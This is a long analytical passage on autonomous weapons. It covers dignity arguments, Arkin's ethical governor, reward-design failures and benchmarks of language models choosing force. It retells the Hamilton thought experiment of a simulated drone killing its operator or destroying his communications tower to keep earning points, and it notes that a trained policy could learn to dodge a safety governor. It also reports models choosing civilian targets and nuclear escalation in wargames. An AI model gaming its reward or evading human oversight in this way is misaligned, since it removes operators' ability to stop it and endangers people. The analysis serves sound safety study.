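The hardest question for Heyns's position is how many lives it would be right to lose in upholding the principle. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine that autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, and think this might well outweigh the objection. Heller says that nobody can refute a person who still rejects the weapons, because the disagreement is about basic values. Heyns accepted in his own report that there could be an obligation to use machines if they could be made to obey the law better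 than people, but he did not give up the question of principle. Most people would find it hard to tell 9,000 families that their relatives had died so that the decision to kill could be made more respectfully. The argument from dignity is more convincing as one serious reason against these weapons than as a reason to prohibit them however many lives they would save.

### Could simulated empathy answer either argument?

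Simulated empathy is behaving like someone who feels for others, without necessarily feeling anything. The two arguments treat the difference between simulated and felt empathy in opposite ways.

The practical argument depends only on behaviour, because if a machine held fire whenever compassion would have stopped a person, the same people would survive whether or not it felt anything. Designers have simulated guilt by having a robot restrict its own weapons after it causes too much harm. Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that programming or training could ever reproduce compassion, but tests could show this prediction to be wrong in particular settings. The gridworld agent that rescued a trapped person is a first step, though it did not face smoke, deception or gunfire. Writing a moving letter of condolence does not show that a language model would hold fire.

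Refusing orders is the hardest part of compassion to simulate. An army can program refusals it approves of, such as never attacking anyone who looks like a child. To address worries about dictators, a machine would have to refuse orders even when its owner wants them carried out, and no dictator would buy such a machine. Bellaby sees a similar problem for armies, because a machine that could really reflect on its instructions might reject them, which would make it too unpredictable to use as a weapon. Without that ability, it would only mimic a moral agent.

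Simulating empathy does not answer the argument from dignity, which is about what the decision-maker understands. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, argues that robots have no living bodies, so they cannot feel pain or care about themselves, let alone others. A perfect imitation of grief would not change that. MacIntosh, who wants to automate as much of the law as possible, also thinks that some parts of morality are open only to robots that can set their own goals and become emotionally invested in them.

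A machine that had feelings might undermine the premise that machines cannot understand the value of a life. But scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything, and its behaviour cannot show whether it does if engineers trained it to behave that way.

### The Martens clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons also try to give these moral arguments legal force through the Martens clause. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and later treaties such as Additional Protocol I repeat it. Where no treaty covers a situation, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch reads the principles of humanity as a duty to respect both life and dignity.

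Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where treaties have no rule. A middle view is that courts should use humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest reading, a weapon can be illegal simply because it offends humanity or public conscience.

Governments argued about the Martens Clause before the International Court of Justice in its 1996 case on nuclear weapons. Britain said that the clause did not by itself make a weapon illegal, and Russia suggested that modern treaties had made it redundant. The court called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find a complete ban on nuclear weapons in it. The clause is therefore unlikely to ban autonomous weapons without a new treaty. It can still influence how courts interpret existing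 rules, and it gives governments a reason to negotiate new ones.

Some scholars want to leave humanity out of the debate because they consider the idea too vague or poorly defined. In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta responds by tracing the African idea of *ubuntu*, or humanity, from precolonial Zimbabwe and describing how the equivalent notion has influenced human rights law, the law of war and international criminal law. This influence shows that lawyers can work with the idea even if it is vague, as courts do with "excessive" harm, but it doesn't show that the idea gives a clear answer about a particular weapon.

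Public conscience depends at least partly on what people think. In a 28-country survey by the polling company Ipsos, commissioned by campaigners and published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to accept such weapons when he described them as protecting US troops. A majority in a poll may therefore reflect a firm moral conviction or only a first reaction to the question.

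### How people judge a machine's decision to kill

Experiments can test some of these reactions. Malle and Scheutz summarise research in which people judged the same life-and-death decision by a human or a machine. In three survey studies they published with colleagues in 2019, participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent. Each could either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike, risking a terrorist attack. Participants judged what the pilot or machine should do, and how much blame it deserved for its choice.

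Seventy-two percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone. In this group, more than 80% said that launching the missile was the right choice, whether a human or a machine had to decide, but they blamed humans and machines differently. The researchers explained this difference by saying that a human pilot's place in a chain of command can justify what he does, and that people did not apply the same justification to the machines.

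In two earlier online experiments with 316 participants, a human or a robot could divert a runaway mine train so that it killed one person instead of four. Participants expected this sacrifice more of the robot than of the human, and blamed the robot more for not making it. The later drone studies found no such difference in what people thought the agent should do, so the difference may depend on the situation.

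These results count against the idea that everyone instinctively holds machines to a different standard when lives are at stake, but we can learn much less from them about dignity. The agreement on launching the missile comes only from people who were willing to judge a machine morally, which excludes more than a quarter of those asked about the AI and almost half of those asked about the drone. Some of the people excluded may have rejected the question for much the same reason as Heyns. The scenario also began with the decision already given to the machine, and a person can believe that it should launch the missile and still think that nobody should have left the choice to it.

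## Machines built to hold back: the ethical governor and later designs

Engineers can design an armed machine to hold fire without simulating compassion. They can leave its targeting software unchanged and put a second program between that software and the weapon. The best-known example is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed with funding from the US Army Research Office. It checks every proposed attack against coded rules and blocks those that fail. It is named after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

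### How the governor decides

The governor stores its rules as constraints, each with a plain-language description, the rule's source, and a logical condition that a computer can evaluate. A prohibition forbids an attack when its condition is true, and an obligation calls for one. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner print one prohibition in full in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. It protects cultural property, and its condition is true if the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

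When the targeting software proposes an attack, the governor works through a fixed sequence.

1. *Authority.* Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need.
2. *Identity.* The sensors supply a label for the target and a degree of certainty, which must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. If it is too low, the machine can move to get a better look.
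3. *Prohibitions.* If the condition of any prohibition is true, the governor blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the machine tells friendly troops to take him prisoner.
4. *Obligations.* At least one obligation must call for the attack. Otherwise the machine carries on with its mission.
5. *Collateral damage.* The program searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with little damage to anything else. If the damage would still be too high, it blocks the attack.

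The check on obligations makes the governor stricter than the law, because soldiers may attack any lawful target, while this machine attacks only if its orders require it. If they do, and the attack passes the other checks, the machine fires, even at an enemy soldier in his bath, because the sequence has no step that could spare him.

The program starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards the points that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected collateral damage. It then looks up the acceptable damage for the target's military importance in a table. The limit is no damage at the lowest of five levels of importance, low damage at the second, medium at the third and fourth, and high at the fifth. If the expected damage exceeds the limit, the program tries a less effective weapon, and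 it stops when none are left.

The researchers invented the values in this table for their tests. Even allowing for that, the table is a poor substitute for the legal test of proportionality, because it has no upper limit for the most important targets. Someone also has to choose each target's level of importance.

### A funeral and a taxi

In one published test, a simulated drone patrols a "kill zone", an area where its orders allow attacks, and finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The researchers had set the targeting software to attack every enemy it identified, so it proposes to fire. The governor determines that the group is inside the kill zone but near a cemetery, which the program counts as a cultural landmark. Because this meets the condition of the rule protecting cultural property, the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule stopped it. The scenario is loosely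 based on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral.

The test shows that the logic works when the system is given the facts, but not that a drone could recognise a funeral or tell the soldiers from other mourners.

The governor's rule also differs from the law in protecting any fighter near cultural property, rather than the property itself. Under the law, such places can also lose their protection if the enemy uses them for military purposes. An enemy who learned how the governor's rule worked could shield his mortars by placing them in a cemetery.

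In a second test, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. It has orders to attack convoys. It carries missiles, assumed to be 20% effective against a small convoy, and 500-pound bombs, assumed to be 90% effective. The program finds a release point from which a bomb would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

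The governor's program stopped at the first weapon that stayed within the limit, even if another attack would have done less harm. Once the bomb qualified, the program did not evaluate a missile. In the researchers' figures, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and a bomb within 2,000 feet. The missile was much less likely to work, so the law might not have required it. The program also had no option to delay the attack until the taxi left, because it searched only weapons and release points. The duty to take precautions would have required a short delay if waiting had no downside.

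### Simulated guilt

The governor acts before an attack. A second component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the machine's weapons after an attack has done more harm than expected. It keeps a running score that the researchers call guilt, although they do not claim that the robot feels anything. Each harmful attack adds

guilt = a × (b − t)

where b is a weighted sum of the harm, t is a threshold for that robot, and a is a factor that falls from 1 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important. The score can only rise during a mission. Each class of weapon has its own limit, with the lowest limits for the most destructive weapons, and the adaptor switches off a class when the score exceeds its limit.

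In the published example, an unmanned helicopter bombs a target and expects no harm to civilians. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects serious damage to a civilian building. The weights are 1 for each civilian death, 50 for underestimating civilian casualties by one level, and 25 for the same error about buildings. With a at 0.75 and t at zero, the attack adds

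0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

This is enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with a missile, kills more civilians and reaches the maximum score of 100. It then can't use any weapons until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission, but it can still fly reconnaissance.

The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The rest comes from the difference between what the robot predicted and what happened. When the robot assesses its own attacks, it adds guilt only if the damage exceeded its estimate, so two deaths that it had predicted and accepted would add nothing unless a person complained. A single friendly casualty raises the score to the maximum. Arkin and colleagues describe all these numbers as placeholders, and a designer could change them, but the score would still work more like a circuit breaker than like remorse.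 This is a reasonable safety feature because a robot should lose access to its largest bombs when its predictions have just failed.

The adaptor depends on someone finding and counting the dead, which is often impossible behind enemy lines. It is also useless for a drone that explodes on impact, which has no later attack to restrict.

### Sign-off and override

A third component, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan call the responsibility advisor in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, is meant to make clear who is responsible for what the machine does. Before a mission, an operator logs in with his name, military number and date of last training, and selects a mission that a commander has already approved. He then reads each obligation to use force, along with related cases from the news, and ticks a box to accept it. The program also shows him any prohibitions that have changed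 since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, the operator can immediately stop an attack that the governor has allowed, without giving a reason. To order an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must enter separate codes, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The program lists each prohibition they are about to break, and it notifies military lawyers and international authorities.

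Arkin and colleagues base this second kind of override on Michael Walzer's argument that leaders may break the rules of war when catastrophe is imminent. The law of war has no such general exception, so using two codes does not make an unlawful attack lawful. The researchers suggest that it may be wise to leave the option out, so that the system can only err on the side of not firing.

Their prototype was incomplete. In the only test they report, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user on two missions, and the program displayed the correct rules both times. This does not show that real operators would read the rules, and people who tick the same boxes before every mission may well stop reading them.

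### What the prototypes left open

Arkin (2009) reports to the Army Research Office in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that the project met all its goals. The evidence is prototypes and videos from MissionLab, the group's own simulation software. There is no public record of an armed force using the governor, the adaptor or the advisor on a real weapon. Arkin's group later adapted the governor for healthcare, where it monitors conversations between carers and patients with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial expressions. If it detects a problem, such as raised voices, it intervenes with words or gestures.

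The most serious objection is that the governor depends on accurate perception but does not provide it. Arkin and colleagues assume that the machine can identify targets accurately, and concede that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that the test scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that robots will eventually have better sensors than people, can combine information from more sources, and can hold fire when in doubt.

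Since then, this reply has become stronger for vehicles but remains weak for people, whose status often depends on their conduct. To hold fire when in doubt, the machine must also estimate how uncertain it is. At the hypothetical checkpoint, even a 99% accurate detector was wrong about half the drivers it flagged. A governor that assumed each flag was 99% certain to be correct would allow shots at the wrongly flagged drivers.

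Another objection is that legal rules need interpretation. Arkin lists translating treaties into a form that machines can use first among his "daunting problems". A programmer can write a condition for "inside the kill zone" but not for "feasible" or "excessive", and the cemetery example shows that even a rule that looks simple can change in translation. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, worries that a finite set of rules could block so many lawful attacks that the weapon would become useless. He has not tested this. Blocking too many attacks is safer for the people in front of the weapon than blocking too few, but it would give commanders a reason to switch the governor off.

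Finally, a filter that blocks attacks does not look for a gentler outcome. If the targeting software at the checkpoint proposes only to shoot, a governor can block the shot but cannot replace it with a warning, which was the best option there. Arkin's governor does slightly more than filter, since it can request a new plan or ask for troops to collect a prisoner. Arkin also expected a deployed system to have ethical limits in its targeting software. Still, the new plan would come from a program whose task is to destroy the target.

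Dennis and Fisher describe robots from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that come closer to the alternative. Before acting, each robot simulates what it and the people around it will do next. It scores each possible action by how close the people and the robot would each come to danger, and by how much nearer the robot would get to its goal. It can therefore leave its task to intercept someone walking into danger. This resembles an empathy-based rule, but the robot relies on simple assumptions about where people are heading and has no model of an enemy who wants to deceive it. A later version considered only a limited set of actions that the underlying controller suggested, which brought back part of the governor's problem.

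### Agents that engineers can verify

Tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. *Model checking* instead uses software to explore every state that a mathematical model of a program can reach, looking for one in which the program breaks a stated rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used it on ETHAN, a system that chooses between emergency plans for unmanned aircraft.

An ordinary planner proposes several plans and marks each with the principles that plan would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or "do not collide with aircraft". ETHAN ranks these violations according to a policy and selects the plan whose violations are least bad. The researchers proved that ETHAN follows its policy, so it chooses a plan that breaks a principle only when every other available plan is worse.

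The proof does not cover the planner's labels. If the planner marks a crowded road as empty, ETHAN will follow its rules and land on it. The proof also does not show that the ranking is right or that the planner suggested the best option. In a weapon, this kind of verification could usefully rule out errors in how a program applies its own rules, but most of the known disasters begin earlier, with a wrong belief about who is in the building or the car.

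### Blocking only the clearest mistakes

A more modest design only blocks attacks on people and things that are nearly always protected, such as hospitals, ambulances with a red cross or red crescent, and people who are surrendering. It does not try to judge whether an attack is lawful. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, who worked on military AI in Australia, have called this "minimally just" AI. People or other software still choose the target, and the added program aborts the attack if it recognises a protected symbol, object or gesture.

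This avoids most of the governor's difficulties. The program only has to recognise a short list of things, some of which their owners have marked for identification. It does not have to work out who is a fighter or what a target is worth. A false detection usually leads to a missed attack. Engineers could also add the program to existing guided missiles, including those that a person aims.

In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook it for a building that Taliban fighters had taken over. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off in a hurry without it. A program that checked the aim point against the list could have stopped the attack if someone had loaded the list.

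The program would do nothing for most civilians, such as a family in an unmarked house, because they carry no symbol. Fighters could also paint red crosses on their trucks. This is already illegal, and armies have relied on people to recognise the symbol by sight despite the risk of abuse, but a machine that always holds fire when it detects the symbol would make cheating more rewarding. A commander could override the block when there is good evidence of abuse. The design therefore works best as an addition to other safeguards, and it does not justify letting a weapon choose its own targets.

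### When the reward counts only destroyed threats

All these designs use rules that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries out actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise that score. The behaviour it learns, called a policy, depends on what the designers chose to reward.

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a now-famous story about how this can go wrong. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites but needed a human operator's permission for each attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed him. After its trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communications tower he used to send his refusals.

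Many newspapers reported this as an experiment. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, which he said had come from outside the military. It is therefore not evidence of what any real or simulated drone has done, but its reasoning can be checked.

Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator refuses permission for four, so it earns 60 points. Without the operator it could earn 100, so killing him would gain it 40. A penalty of 1,000 points makes this a bad choice, but destroying the tower would also gain it 40 and carries no penalty. The trainers could penalise that too, but the drone might then fly somewhere with bad reception.

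The drone in the story gains by destroying the tower only if it may fire when it hears nothing. If it must treat silence as a refusal, destroying the tower reduces its score from 60 to zero, so it has a reason to protect the link. This default is a better safeguard than a growing list of penalties, but it would let an enemy stop the drone from firing by jamming the link. Giving the drone 10 points for every refusal it obeys would also remove its reason to attack the operator, but it could then earn points by proposing to bomb hospitals, which he would be sure to refuse.

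A less dramatic failure is more likely. At a checkpoint, a machine rewarded for destroying threats gets 10 points for killing an attacker but none if the attacker turns back after a warning, so it learns not to warn. If its own software decides who counted as a threat, it can also raise its score by labelling more people as attackers.

The designers could avoid this by subtracting points for harm to anyone and giving none for kills. The training score would then count harm as an empathy-based rule does. But the machine would learn only from simulated people. If simulated drivers always understand a warning shot, it would learn to treat anyone who keeps driving after one as an attacker.

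*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns more generally that AI systems may develop sub-goals that serve their main task but conflict with human values. A governor between the learned policy and the weapon would help, because it would block a forbidden shot no matter how many points the policy would earn by firing. But if the policy trains with the governor in place, it may learn to avoid triggering the governor, for instance by approaching from an angle where the red cross is hidden from the camera. The governor would need sensors that the policy does not control.

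Learning can also produce rules that people can read. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It turns the verdicts into explicit comparisons, such as how much privacy it may give up for a given gain in safety, and can use these to explain a choice. The ethicists judged medical cases, on which experts may agree more often than on air strikes.

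### Language models that write and check rules

Language models could help with interpretation, because they can apply a rule written in ordinary words to a description of a scene. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a model that writes safety rules for ordinary robots, invents a situation that challenges each rule, and amends the rule to make it more general. A process like this might have revealed the problem with mortars in the cemetery before an enemy discovered it.

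A model could also take the governor's place and judge whether a proposed attack is lawful. It would not need a separate condition for every rule, and it could state its reasons. But engineers could not verify it the way they verified ETHAN, and its stated reasons might not be the ones that produced its answer. According to *ARC* (2026), none of the leading models of 2025 kept violations below 30% on a simpler task, a Google DeepMind test of whether they respect a robot's physical limits. Newer models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, it would be safer to let such a model block attacks but never approve them.

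### ASIMOV: measuring ethical difficulty

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to measure whether autonomous weapons behave ethically. Its programme, ASIMOV, is named after the science fiction writer and is unrelated to a Google DeepMind benchmark of the same name. DARPA (2024) says the programme builds neither weapons nor the software for them. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." In December 2024 DARPA announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales.

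DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out two phases over 24 months. Contractors develop a benchmark that rates how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well a weapon performs in it. DARPA then checks how many scenarios the benchmark can handle and how much its scores change when a scenario changes slightly. In the second phase, the contractors must simplify the benchmark while keeping 90% of its coverage. The benchmark must reflect both the law of war and the commander's intent, so a machine that spared a lawful target against orders might lose points.

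DARPA does not appear to have published overall results, but some of the contractors' work is public. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that is almost certainly part of the programme. It uses ASIMOV's readiness levels and runs on Duality's simulator, and its team includes Duality and Kitware. Duality AI (2025) has announced that the two companies work together on ASIMOV. Language models convert written scenarios into simulations, and the software then creates thousands of variations. The first system tested was a drone that searched for objects such as a mobile radar and reported them without firing at anything.

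The benchmark breaks five broad principles, such as "responsible" and "reliable", into 135 things that a simulator can measure. Each is a check with a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score in a run is the lowest difficulty among the checks it passed. In the published example, a drone passes checks rated 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30. In the next run, it fails the check rated 30, so its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 66%, but a buyer who compared only the scores would prefer the run with the failure.

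The label "ethical difficulty" is also misleading in the main example, vehicle detection, where difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. These determine how hard it is to see a vehicle, not how hard it is to decide what to do about it. DARPA's call for proposals had asked for a focus on how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than on how well they detect objects. Good detection does prevent wrongful attacks, but a drone could score highly on it without ever having to choose between a target and a taxi.

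Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), researchers at the University of New South Wales, propose a way to combine several ethical measures into one in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. Software would set the weight of each measure during large simulations, when there are too many decisions for a person to review. A commander would approve the measures beforehand and choose among the best plans at the end. The weights would depend on how much each measure varies between scenarios, because a measure that barely varies does little to separate good plans from bad ones.

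This makes sense for choosing between plans, but the paper openly acknowledges an alarming consequence. If casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little, so they should count for less. A commander who saw only the plans left after this process might never learn that all of them would kill too many people. The paper also assumes that good measures already exist for the ethical attributes, including proportionality, but nobody has solved that problem.

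## How AI models and people decide on force when tested

Most published tests of how AI decides on force use large language models, which read a written scenario and pick from a list of actions. These tests are weak evidence of how a weapon would behave in the field. The drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without human control run image-recognition software. Their hardest task is recognising what is in front of them, such as a hospital, but a written scenario gives the model that information. The tests are more relevant to decision support, because the US military is paying for language models that draft plans for commanders.

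### Ninety simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air war using three models: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could take three actions from a list of 30. Half were actions such as diplomacy and cyber operations. The other half were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

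| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries taking three actions over 14 turns make 252 choices. If these were random, about 42 would have been attacks on civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 clearly chose such targets less often than chance. But the law bans any attack on a civilian object. The dual-use strikes may have been lawful, depending on what the enemy used each port or bridge for and who was nearby. The strike counts don't include this information.

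Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks, ranging from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The strikes LLaMA-3.1 chose had an average figure of 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Every civilian target had a figure above 30, the level at which American commanders in Iraq in 2003 reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President.

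Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 were the only two models with a statistically significant difference between them in the number of civilian strikes. The region where Drinkall set the war made no significant difference to civilian strikes, although two models hit more dual-use targets in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

Drinkall concedes that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on their list were strikes. The rise in harm over time may be partly due to each model fighting copies of itself. The casualty figures don't account for the time of day, warnings or how many people live nearby, so they are useful for ranking models but not for predicting deaths. No officers played the same game, so nobody knows whether people would have chosen fewer civilian targets. All three models are now several generations old.

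### Escalation in 2024 and since

Drinkall adapted the simulation from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Most of the models in that study escalated conflicts between invented countries, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. Telling a model to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its actions, which made it a poor substitute for a group of real people.

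In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude crossed the threshold Payne set for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may overstate actual use because they also include threats of all-out nuclear attack, which rank above the threshold on Payne's scale. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

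GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less use of nuclear weapons. They asked eight models single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2%.

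Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Some of the difference between their results comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would give about a 28% chance per game. The rest probably comes from the setup, since a model in Payne's games faced an opponent that kept escalating.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

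Users may be able to reduce a model's escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from two interventions that require little expertise. The experiment used one small model without safety training, so the results need to be replicated on other models.

### Refusing an order and choosing a target

Models usually refuse when someone openly asks them to break the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violations such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused over 98%. Yet GPT-4o chose at least one civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations, where nobody had asked it to. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to the targets it will propose by itself.

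In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945 and checked whether the recommended actions complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31% of the time. When the researchers compressed the small model further, as engineers do to fit software onto cheap hardware, its compliance fell to 7.5%. The compressed model still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision, exceeding the five seconds the researchers considered acceptable in combat.

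The small models are more relevant to a weapon that has to work without a radio link, because it can't use a model running in a data centre. A manufacturer would presumably train a model for the task first, which Li and colleagues did not do.

Their scores also have a weakness. The three language models that did the marking, using checklists written by experts in military law, were among the nine models tested, and two of them took the top two places. Disproportionate force made up the largest group of violations, 38%, but reasonable commanders can disagree about what is disproportionate, and the score depends on how the experts wrote the checklist.

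Refusals in WARBENCH followed politics more than law. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

### What American troops reported in Iraq

Arkin's case for robots relies partly on a 2006 survey in which the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted to mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat them all as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

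Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating people. This supports Arkin's claim that emotion makes soldiers behave worse, although the fighting may cause both the anger and the abuse.

The survey covered attitudes and abuse that mostly fell short of shooting, but did not measure unlawful killing. People may hide misconduct even in an anonymous questionnaire. The team focused on units that had seen heavy combat, so the percentages do not represent the whole force, let alone other armies. A robot that never abused anyone would score better than these soldiers on the survey's measure of abuse, but might still shoot more civilians by mistake.

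People can also improve. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported in 2011 that after a brigade in Iraq received ethics training, the share of soldiers who admitted to damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Still, comparisons of future machines with the soldiers of 2006 should allow for better training as well as better software.

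### Police officers in shooting experiments

In a 2002 study by Joshua Correll and colleagues, video game players saw Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. They had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" within a fraction of a second. Players, most of them students, were faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black and faster to spare an unarmed man if he was white. When they had less time, they shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

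In a 2007 study by Correll's group, race had less effect on police officers' decisions about whether to shoot than on those of other Denver residents, though the two groups showed a similar racial bias in reaction times. Mekawi and Bresin combined 42 studies in 2015 and found the same bias in reaction times, along with a greater readiness to shoot Black targets. The effects were small on average.

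More realistic tests have sometimes produced the opposite result. In 2016, Lois James and colleagues had 80 officers respond to life-sized videos with a modified pistol. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and mistakenly shot fewer unarmed Black suspects. They may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or feared the consequences of shooting a Black man. The button-pressing game is less open to these influences, but it omits other things an officer would notice. Neither kind of experiment measures the size of racial bias in actual policing.

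Police records do not settle whether officers discriminate in their use of force either. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) explains that the records cover only people whom officers stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the records include many harmless encounters that would not have happened with white people, and these can hide discrimination in the use of force.

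Wrong information can have a much larger effect than race had in these experiments. Paul Taylor sent 306 officers into a simulated trespassing call in which a man suddenly pulled a phone from his clothing. When the dispatcher had said nothing about an object, 28% of officers shot him, compared with 62% when the dispatcher had said the man appeared to have a gun.

AI may soon supply such information. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested whether eleven language models rated the same emergency call as more urgent when the caller described the suspect as a Black man. The description had no measurable effect in three of the five scenarios. It slightly raised the urgency rating in English in a scenario about a drunk man outside a bar, and lowered the rating in another scenario. These results are encouraging, but the models were rating written calls, and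 the test did not include decisions about whether to shoot.

### When people and machines are wrong together

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that fighters also used and flew towards the ship. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system show an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter. Navy investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The ship's large screens made this easier because they did not show altitude.

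Although the people misjudged the situation in this case and the machine had the right data, a machine following a simple threat-based rule might also have fired, because the aircraft was approaching the ship and had not answered radio warnings. Another person, David Carlson, who commanded an American frigate nearby, had looked at the same aircraft and correctly concluded that it was not a threat.

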